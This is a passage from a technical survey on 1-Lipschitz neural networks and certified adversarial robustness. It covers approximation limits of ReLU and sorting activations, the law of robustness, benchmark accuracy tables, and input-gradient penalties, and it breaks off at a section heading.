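A function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't match a target whose slope exceeds 1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, give x² as an example. This limits networks that predict a quantity, but a classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that if a network g has a constant L, then g/L has a constant of 1 and makes the same predictions. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in a hundred classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. It reached 99.96% accuracy, which is possible only by memorising the images.

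Béthune and colleagues also prove that if two classes within a bounded region don't touch, some 1-Lipschitz function has the right sign on both. The decision boundary can be as complicated as necessary, because the constraint only limits how fast the score rises away from it. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged curve with almost fractal detail.

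Rescaling a network preserves its accuracy but doesn't improve its certificates. Dividing each weight matrix of a ReLU network by its spectral norm, and adjusting the biases to match, makes the network 1-Lipschitz. But if the product of the spectral norms is a loose bound on the original network's Lipschitz constant, this shrinks the margins far more than necessary. To get good certificates, a network therefore has to represent an accurate classifier and use as much of the permitted slope as possible.

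The signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, the steepest a 1-Lipschitz function can have. Brau and colleagues explain that the score of a two-class 1-Lipschitz network can never exceed the distance to the boundary in magnitude. If the score equals the signed distance, the certificate is exact, but many common layers can't provide the slope this requires.

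### What ReLU layers lose

The absolute value |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and |x| − 1 is the signed distance to a boundary at −1 and 1. The usual ReLU network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two weight matrices, the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 1), each with a spectral norm of √2. The product of these norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, twice the true constant. If each layer must have a norm of 1, the rescaled network computes |x|/2, which certifies only half the true distance.

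Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, however wide or deep, can represent |x| with a product bound below 2 when the layer norms are those induced by the maximum norm. Their proof adds up the sizes of all the changes in slope along a line and the sizes of the slopes at its two ends. ReLU can't increase this total, and a layer can multiply it by at most the layer's norm, so a network with a product bound of k has a total of at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has a size of 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2.

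Each additional turn makes the bound worse. A zigzag with nine turns between slopes of −1 and 1 has a total of 20, so its product bound is at least 10 although its Lipschitz constant is 1. The sine function has infinitely many turns, so no finite bound is enough to approximate it along the whole line.

Huster and colleagues extend this limit to the Euclidean norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its operator norm induced by the maximum norm. This assumption fails for the column (1, 1), whose spectral norm is √2 and whose other norm is 1. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* gives a different argument for the Euclidean case. Layers with spectral norms of at most 1 never lengthen the gradient, so a network built from them can have a slope of 1 only if every layer preserves the gradient's length. ReLU does this only if all the neurons that receive part of the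 gradient are active. If this holds for almost every input, no neuron that affects the output ever switches off, so the network is linear.

This theorem rules out representing |x| exactly, but not approximating it closely. The same conflict still appears in training. When the researchers trained networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the ReLU network's steepest slopes over the training data were closer to 8. Without a limit, almost none of its neurons were active more than 40% of the time. With tighter limits, neurons were active more often, and in the worst case about 10% of them were always active, so they added no nonlinearity.

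### Sorting instead of switching off

The remedy in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* is GroupSort, an activation function that divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two, GroupSort is the MinMax activation of the GloRo networks. It can compute the absolute value exactly:

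1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Sorting in descending order gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The output layer multiplies these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds them, which gives |x|.

Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1. The paper also proves that if a network has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, one can replace its weight matrices with matrices whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function the network computes. This result is a reason to combine GroupSort with orthogonal layers.

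Networks that sort their activations in pairs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which has two requirements. First, for any two inputs and any two output values that the Lipschitz limit allows, some network must produce those values at those inputs. A linear function can do this. Second, given any two networks, other networks must be able to compute the larger and the smaller of their outputs at every input. Running the two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives both.

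However, the theorem limits the weights in an unusual way. Each row of the first matrix may have a Euclidean length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices may add up to at most 1. The proof places two networks side by side, which respects these limits. Under a limit on the spectral norm, the combined first layer could have a norm of up to √2, so the proof fails. The paper therefore leaves the question open for networks with constrained spectral norms, the kind used in its own Euclidean experiments and in those of Béthune and colleagues. It reports finding no function that such networks could not approximate in practice.

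In one experiment, each 1-Lipschitz network with orthogonal weights had to make its average output on one set of points exceed its average on another by as much as possible. The best 1-Lipschitz function for this task is a cone with a slope of 1, which achieves a difference of 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
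| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Sorting in pairs | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding layers improved the ReLU networks only slightly. Sorting the whole layer worked best here, although the researchers say it is often harder to train than sorting in pairs.

### Residual layers with ReLU

ReLU can preserve the gradient if the layer has a different structure. For example, the convex potential layer x − 2θᵀReLU(θx), where θ is the row (−1, 1)/√2, sorts a pair (x₁, x₂) exactly as GroupSort does. If x₁ is larger, ReLU returns 0 and the pair stays as it is. If x₂ is larger, the layer subtracts (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁) and returns (x₂, x₁).

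Murari and colleagues use this layer to prove that 1-Lipschitz ReLU residual networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. One of their proofs starts from piecewise linear functions. Such a function is the maximum of several minimums, each taken over several linear functions with slopes of at most 1. The network computes the linear functions in its first layer, then finds the minimums and the maximum by sorting.

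A first layer that computes k copies of one linear function with slope 1 has a norm of √k. Murari and colleagues therefore leave the first layer unconstrained and only require the complete network to be 1-Lipschitz, a condition that is difficult to enforce. The theorem doesn't cover existing networks of this type, which limit the first layer's norm to 1.

A second theorem avoids the problem by computing the linear functions one at a time. The network carries a copy of the input through all its layers, along with two numbers to compare and a running maximum. For d inputs it needs a width of only d + 3, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image, and every layer has an explicit limit. But it needs extra linear layers between the residual ones, and the theorem sets no limit on the depth. It also covers only a single output, which is enough for two classes. The first theorem extends to several outputs, but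 the networks that approximate the function may then exceed the Lipschitz limit.

### Limits in the maximum norm

Preserving the gradient is not enough when perturbations are measured in the maximum norm. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, study inputs made of d zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in this norm, so a 1-Lipschitz function can certify a radius of 1/2 for any labelling. But for many simple labellings, networks with ordinary layers and activation functions that act on each neuron separately can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d).

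One such labelling is the logical OR, which is true if at least one input is 1. In the maximum norm, a layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1. There are d ways to change a single entry of the all-zero input from 0 to 1. The resulting changes in a first-layer neuron, before activation, have the same sizes as its d weights, so those sizes add up to at most 1. The activation function can't increase them. Later neurons combine the changes using absolute weights that also add up to at most 1, so the total remains at most 1 through to the output.

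At least one of the d changes in the output is therefore at most 1/d. The score goes from negative to positive between the two inputs for that change, so its absolute value at one of them is at most 1/(2d), and so is the certified radius there. For MNIST, where d = 784, this bound is about 0.0006, while the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3.

The argument applies to any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, including the absolute value, which preserves the gradient. To see why the choice of norm matters, consider the larger of two non-negative numbers:

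max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2.

In the Euclidean norm, an orthogonal layer can compute the sum and difference, each divided by √2, and the output layer can weight each by 1/√2, so both layers have a norm of 1. In the maximum norm, the first layer has to divide the sum and difference by 2, so the output layer needs weights of 1 and 1, which give it a norm of 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that no such network can approximate the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1 with an error below 1/2 − 1/(2d). A constant output of 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2, so for large d the network can hardly do better.

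Sorting avoids this limit, but sorting in pairs requires many layers. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of layers must exceed log₂ d to approximate the largest of d numbers well, and must grow in proportion to d to represent every true-or-false function of d inputs. Earlier studies used at most four layers. These lower bounds are consistent with the approximation theorem for GroupSort, which allows any depth. Two layers are enough if each neuron instead computes the maximum-norm distance between its input and a trained vector.

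### How large the network must be

A function with a small Lipschitz constant may also require many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound for networks that fit noisy labels. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and p the number of trainable parameters. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the global Lipschitz constant is at least

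(ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and ε is how far the network's mean squared training error is below σ². The result holds with high probability over the choice of training data and has four main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise that the inputs can't predict.
- The training error is below the noise level, so the network has partly memorised the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L is within about L/√d of its average at nearly all inputs. Suitably scaled Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
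- The parameters are not astronomically large. Their size grows at most polynomially with n and d.

The proof compares the number of functions a network can compute with the chance that a given one fits the data. Suppose each label is randomly 1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L stays so close to its average that it can't often be near both 1 and −1. Its chance of fitting all n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, if L is at least about √(nd/p).

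A network can fit n labels with about n parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. Keeping it fixed as the data grow requires about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that this many are also enough for data such as random points on a sphere, because a network can place a separate bump of the right height around each training point.

Dividing the scores by L doesn't avoid the bound, since it moves the outputs away from the labels and raises the squared error. The bound doesn't apply if the labels contain no noise or if training stops before the network fits the noise. In those cases, a smooth function with few parameters may be enough. For deep networks, the bound also depends on the layerwise product bound. If the product bound is at most B, p · log B replaces p in the formula, so depth matters little as long as B isn't too large.

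Bubeck and Sellke compare their result with earlier experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They assume that the images vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways rather than 784, which puts nd between about 10⁶ and 10⁷. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. These parameter counts overlap with the range for nd, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under maximum-norm attacks, while the theorem concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

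Later papers relax the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for networks of any size, because adding points to a bounded region brings neighbours closer together, and noise can give neighbours different labels. With two input dimensions and 10,000 examples, this second bound is of order 100, but with thousands of dimensions it is negligible for any realistic dataset. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension from squared error to common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and training examples that are not independent.

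### Whether training finds the function

Huster and colleagues penalised the product bound of ReLU networks on MNIST and obtained certificates far weaker than the distances between the images would allow. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, and neither larger networks nor longer training helped much. They concluded that the networks were underfitting. Their results are consistent with the limits of ReLU layers under a product bound, but don't show how much of the weakness came from the layers and how much from training.

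Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor fit to the loss. For two classes with labels y of 1 and −1, the usual cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

where the temperature τ is normally 1. If an input is 0.5 from the decision boundary, the score of a 1-Lipschitz network has a size of at most 0.5. The loss is then at least 0.47 even if the prediction is correct, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0. Training continues to push for larger scores on inputs that the network already classifies correctly. With τ = 20, the loss can fall to 0.00005, and the inputs that the network still gets wrong dominate the training.

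When τ is very small, the loss is almost a straight line in the score y · f(x), so training raises the average score and may misclassify a small group of inputs to do so. In an example with two clusters per class, one containing 90% of the class and the other 10%, a network trained with a low τ did not fit the small clusters, while one trained with a high τ did. Béthune and colleagues prove that the function with the best average score can misclassify almost half of the inputs even when the classes don't overlap.

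An unconstrained network doesn't need a different τ, because it can scale up its own scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that as its cross-entropy loss approaches zero, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. Two training examples with different labels are a fixed distance apart, so the slope between them has to increase as their scores move further apart. A 1-Lipschitz network's slope can't exceed 1, so the default of τ = 1 can make it less accurate than its layers would allow.

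## What global constraints cost in accuracy

A classifier can be accurate even with a limit on its Lipschitz constant. But the 1-Lipschitz networks that researchers have trained so far make more mistakes than ordinary networks, and far fewer of their predictions can be certified at large radii than at small ones.

### Results since 2021

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at three commonly used Euclidean radii. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered test images, and all accuracies are percentages. Hu and colleagues compiled the earlier figures for comparison with LipNeXt. LiResNet is an older residual network from the same research group. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, an orthogonal network. Only the last row uses images that a diffusion model generated to resemble those in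 CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CPL (2021) | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
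| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt (2026), generated images | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, clean accuracy rose by about 10 points in five years and certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 12. But at 108/255, the highest certified accuracy without generated images is still AOL's 49.0% from 2022. Even this radius is small, since shifting all 3,072 values of an image by two brightness steps moves it slightly further than 108/255.

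On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radii of 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean, small-radius training | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, radius-1 training | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1,000 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
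| LipNeXt | 2,000 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Training for the larger radius lowered the biggest network's clean accuracy by 16 points. A radius of 1 also allows a smaller change to each input value on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so a Euclidean distance of 1 can shift them all by only about two-thirds of a brightness step.

### Comparison with other networks

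*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports that an ordinary nine-layer convolutional network classifies 94% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. That is 9 points more than LipNeXt trained without generated images, but only about 1 point more than LipNeXt trained with them. LipNeXt had an advantage in the second comparison because it used more data and a much larger network. Ordinary networks pretrained on far larger image collections exceed 99% on CIFAR-10 and reach about 90% on ImageNet, where LipNeXt reaches 57.0%.

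Adversarially trained networks are harder to compare. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. LipNeXt's 73.2% at 36/255 is close, but the two tests allow different changes to an image. The attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, which can move an image about twelve times as far in Euclidean distance as LipNeXt's radius. LipNeXt's radius also includes some changes that exceed the attack's limit, such as changing a single pixel value by 36/255.

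The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy is at most 73.71%, while LipNeXt's is at least 73.2%. Perfect accuracy may not be the right target in the maximum-norm test, because when Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that their network misclassified, people got many of them wrong too.

A fairer comparison uses the Euclidean norm for both. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reported about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at a distance of 128/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller distance of 108/255, and both results rely on generated images. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) had already reported 62.8% accuracy under projected gradient descent at 100/255.

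Loose certificates explain some of this roughly 29-point gap. In the AutoAttack tests of 1-Lipschitz networks mentioned earlier, accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by at most 21.7 points, even at a radius of 1. If LipNeXt's certificates are about as loose, LipNeXt would still be less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network.

Networks can also rank differently by certified accuracy than by accuracy under attack. At 108/255, a SOC network has a certified accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 33.0% for CPL. But when Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) attacked such networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, CPL was much more accurate than SOC and Cayley. They suggest that the true Lipschitz constant of CPL networks is below the theoretical bound, which makes the certificates smaller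 than necessary.

Finally, certified accuracy figures assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program when the network ran with ordinary floating-point rounding. Someone who controls the weights can make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's remedy is to add a separate bound on how far rounding can shift the outputs anywhere within the certified radius. Without such a bound, certified accuracy is a guaranteed lower limit on robust accuracy only if the network runs in exact arithmetic.

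### Where the accuracy goes

The constraint itself seems to cause little of the drop in clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture with two values of a constant in the loss function, which divides the scores by their standard deviation plus that constant. When the constant is 0, scaling all the scores equally doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't favor larger margins. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy, close to that of an ordinary network, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 0.0%. With a constant of 0.1, small scores raised the loss, and certified accuracy rose to 61.7% while clean accuracy fell to 76.8%.

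Béthune and colleagues also reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network by adjusting the loss. These results suggest that most of the drop in accuracy comes from requiring large margins.

If a network assigns two images to different classes, their certified radii can't add up to more than the distance between them. This limits margins, because moving the boundary away from one image may bring it closer to another. If the only feature that distinguishes two classes changes an image by 0.1, a network that relies on that feature can't certify both the original and the changed image to a radius above 0.05.

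Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks lack the capacity to give every image a large margin. Their theorem uses a margin loss that is 1 for a misclassified image, falls as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a chosen margin. With high probability, the average margin loss on the training images is at least

error rate on new images − 2R − a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available functions can match random labels. Lowering the Lipschitz constant lowers an upper bound on R. But the theorem only relates performance on the training images to performance on new images. If R is small, a network that makes many errors on new images must also do badly on the training images. This does not imply that a small R causes the errors on new images.

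On CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz networks do much better on the training images than on new ones. Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network whose certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images. They also trained a fully connected network for 3,000 passes, without random crops or flips and with larger target margins. They could certify its predictions on almost every training image at a radius of 1, but it did much worse on new images. Capacity was therefore not the main obstacle at this dataset size, although larger datasets may need larger networks.

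Prach and Lampert attribute the difference to a lack of data. Ordinary networks can use features that change an image only slightly, but a certifiably robust network has to rely on larger ones, which may be harder to learn. They prove this in an artificial setting where each input has 17 numbers. The first 16 are each 1 or −1, and an arbitrary table assigns a class to each of their 65,536 combinations. The last number is tiny, and its sign also gives the class.

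A classifier that reads the last number is always right on unperturbed inputs, but a tiny perturbation can set that number to 0. A robust classifier has to rely on the table instead, and 1,000 training examples reveal at most 1.5% of its entries. A classifier trained on those examples can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible tables, is below 51%. A perfect robust classifier exists for every table, but the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

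Prach and Lampert looked for small but useful features in the photographs of CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 components account for only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only those components classified 85% of the test images correctly. Because the variations are so small, a network with a global Lipschitz constraint has little room to turn them into large margins between classes.

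These features explain only part of the gap. With just the first 512 components, an ordinary network still reached 91% accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached 61% certified accuracy. Some of the gap must therefore come from features within those larger components that are hard to learn with a margin.

### Trading clean accuracy for radius

Researchers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up by changing the loss. Brau and colleagues describe losses for 1-Lipschitz networks as policies for allocating a fixed margin budget. The loss that Prach and Lampert used for their AOL networks has two settings, an offset u and a temperature t. With two classes and a margin of M in favour of the correct one, it equals

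t · log(1 + exp((u − M)/t)).

The offset is roughly the margin that training aims for, and corresponds to a certified radius of u/√2. The temperature controls how much training concentrates on images below that margin. With u = √2 and t = 1/4, the loss falls by 0.84 per unit of additional margin at M = 1, but only by 0.09 at M = 2. With t = 1, the two rates are 0.60 and 0.36, so training continues to widen margins that are already large. (This temperature divides the scores, whereas Béthune and colleagues' τ multiplies them, so a high t acts like a low τ.)

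Prach and Lampert trained a small AOL network on CIFAR-10 with five settings of u and t, changing both in proportion, so the table shows their combined effect.

| Target radius u/√2 | Temperature t | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
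| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

Increasing the target radius from 1/16 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points but raises certified accuracy at 108/255 from 3.3% to 47.9%. For every radius in the table, the best target is larger than the radius. At a target of 16, every accuracy falls. No image comes close to that margin, so the loss is almost linear, as it is with a very low τ.

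The large AOL network used a target of 1 and a temperature of 1/4, settings that favour large radii. This partly explains its 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255. At a radius of 1 it certified 23.7%. Cayley layers had 3 points more clean accuracy but certified only 32.1% at 108/255, about the same as the small AOL network with a target of 1/4. A difference between networks at a single radius can therefore come from the loss rather than the layers.

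Lai and colleagues designed their logit annealing loss to use the margins more efficiently. It multiplies an offset cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class after the offset. This factor is close to zero for images with large margins, so training concentrates on the others. On CIFAR-100, the loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. On ImageNet, it raised BRONet's clean accuracy by half a percentage point and its certified accuracy from 36.4% to 37.6% at 36/255 and from 17.5% to 19.6% at 108/255. But on CIFAR-10, it lowered the larger BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%.

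### What reduces the cost

Changing the type of layer makes little difference to certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues trained seven versions of LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with generated images, each with a different method of limiting the Lipschitz constant of its convolutions. Certified accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 78.3% at a radius of 36/255 and from 52.2% to 54.5% at 108/255. The version with Cayley layers reached 77.7% at 36/255, compared with 61.4% for the Cayley network of 2021. The architecture, loss and training data must account for most of that improvement.

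More training data reliably improves certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller sets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the number of images added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. At that rate, going from 62% to 90% would take about 50 times as many images. Increasing computation without adding images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

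One possible explanation is that new images are easier to certify when similar training images are nearby. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 independent ways. If so, doubling the dataset brings the nearest training image only about 2.4% closer. Getting neighbours within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images, so copying the label of the nearest training image is not a practical way to achieve robustness.

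Generated images seem to improve certified accuracy less than real ones. Adding four million generated images, 80 times as many as in the original training set, raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1%. A gain of 5 points per doubling would have raised it to nearly 100%. Prach and Lampert suggest that the generated images may be lower in quality, and find that additional images help less if the network stays the same size. The generated images also contain some outside information, because the researchers who made them filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images.

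In LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results, the effects of size and data depend on the radius. Each entry below is the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 64 to 256 million parameters, original images | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Adding generated images, 256 million parameters | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| From 256 to 512 million parameters, generated images | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

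Training on generated images improves certified accuracy most at the largest radius, while using a larger network mainly improves clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius. Hu and colleagues report that enlarging LipNeXt further without generated images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. They attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which the margins a network learns around its training images do not carry over to new images.

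ImageNet has more than a million training images, and larger networks help there even at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues tested this on 400 of its 1,000 classes by widening a 32-layer LipNeXt in four steps, each roughly doubling the number of parameters. Certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points per step, from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%.

Depth helped less. With the width fixed, certified accuracy rose from 24.7% at 16 layers to 26.2% at 32 and 26.9% at 64, then fell to 26.8% at 128. When Hu and colleagues fixed the size at a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

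Extra training data can replace some of this model size. Two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 37.6% to 40.7% at a radius of 36/255. This is half a point below the largest LipNeXt, which has more than twenty times as many parameters but was trained without generated images.

The largest remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at larger radii. When LipNeXt is trained with generated images, its certified accuracy is below its clean accuracy by 11 points at a radius of 36/255, 24 points at 72/255 and 37 points at 108/255. At 108/255, about 40% of its correct predictions have no certificate, although the images in the dataset are far enough apart to allow much larger radii. On ImageNet, the network trained for a radius of 1 misclassifies 59% of the test images and cannot certify almost half of the rest.

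## Penalties on the gradient at training points

A pointwise gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the network's steepness at each training point. It leaves the weights and layers unconstrained. Some versions penalize the steepness of the loss, and others that of the class scores.

### The two penalties

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, train a classifier to minimise the average over the training data of

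ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ(x) is the cross-entropy loss at the input x, ∇ℓ(x) is its gradient with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced a similar penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data.

In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) choose the norm of the gradient penalty to match the attack. The Euclidean norm suits attacks of limited Euclidean length. For maximum-norm attacks, which can change every input value by up to ε, they penalise the square of the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The loss can rise by about ε times this sum, because the attacker can move each value in whichever direction raises the loss. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient are 0.001, its Euclidean norm is only about 0.055, but the sum is about 3.1, so changing every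 value by 8/255 could raise the loss by about 0.1.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Jacobian J of the class scores instead:

ℓ(x) + (λ/2) · ‖J(x)‖²,

where ‖J(x)‖ is the Frobenius norm, so its square is the sum of the squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a small value means that the scores change slowly in every direction at x. A more recent variant, in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025), penalises a norm equal to the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the slope of the steepest single score.

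Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes both kinds of penalty in terms of the product Jᵀv. If v contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each score, Jᵀv is the loss gradient. If v has a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere, Jᵀv is the gradient of one score, and summing the squared lengths of these gradients over all scores gives the squared Frobenius norm of J. The loss penalty therefore measures the size of only one weighted combination of the score gradients.

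These penalties average over the training points, so they can be small even when the gradient is large at a few points. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* contrasts averaging with penalising the largest gradient norm in the data. Squaring the norm before averaging is a compromise between the two, because it gives more weight to points with larger gradients.

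### How training computes them

Ordinary training uses backpropagation to find how the loss changes with the weights. A gradient penalty also requires the network's input gradient and how that gradient changes with the weights. Double backpropagation finds the input gradient with one backward pass, then differentiates through that calculation. In the experiments by Ross and Doshi-Velez, this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

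The exact penalty on the Jacobian J needs one backward pass per class, which means 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by choosing a random unit vector v, computing the squared length of Jᵀv and multiplying it by the number of classes. On average, this gives the squared Frobenius norm of J. For example, if J has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), its squared norm is 50. Choosing v = (1, 0) gives 2 · 9 = 18 and choosing v = (0, 1) gives 2 · 41 = 82, which average to 50.

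A single estimate can be far off, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. With batches of 100 MNIST images, one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norms as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Finlay and Oberman replace double backpropagation with a finite difference. Let d be the gradient's direction, ∇ℓ(x)/‖∇ℓ(x)‖, or zero if the gradient is zero. For a small step h,

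‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)².

One backward pass computes d. The program then treats d as fixed, and a second ordinary pass differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01 and found this method roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, training took about 33 hours on four GPUs, compared with 20 hours without the penalty.

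### What a small gradient controls

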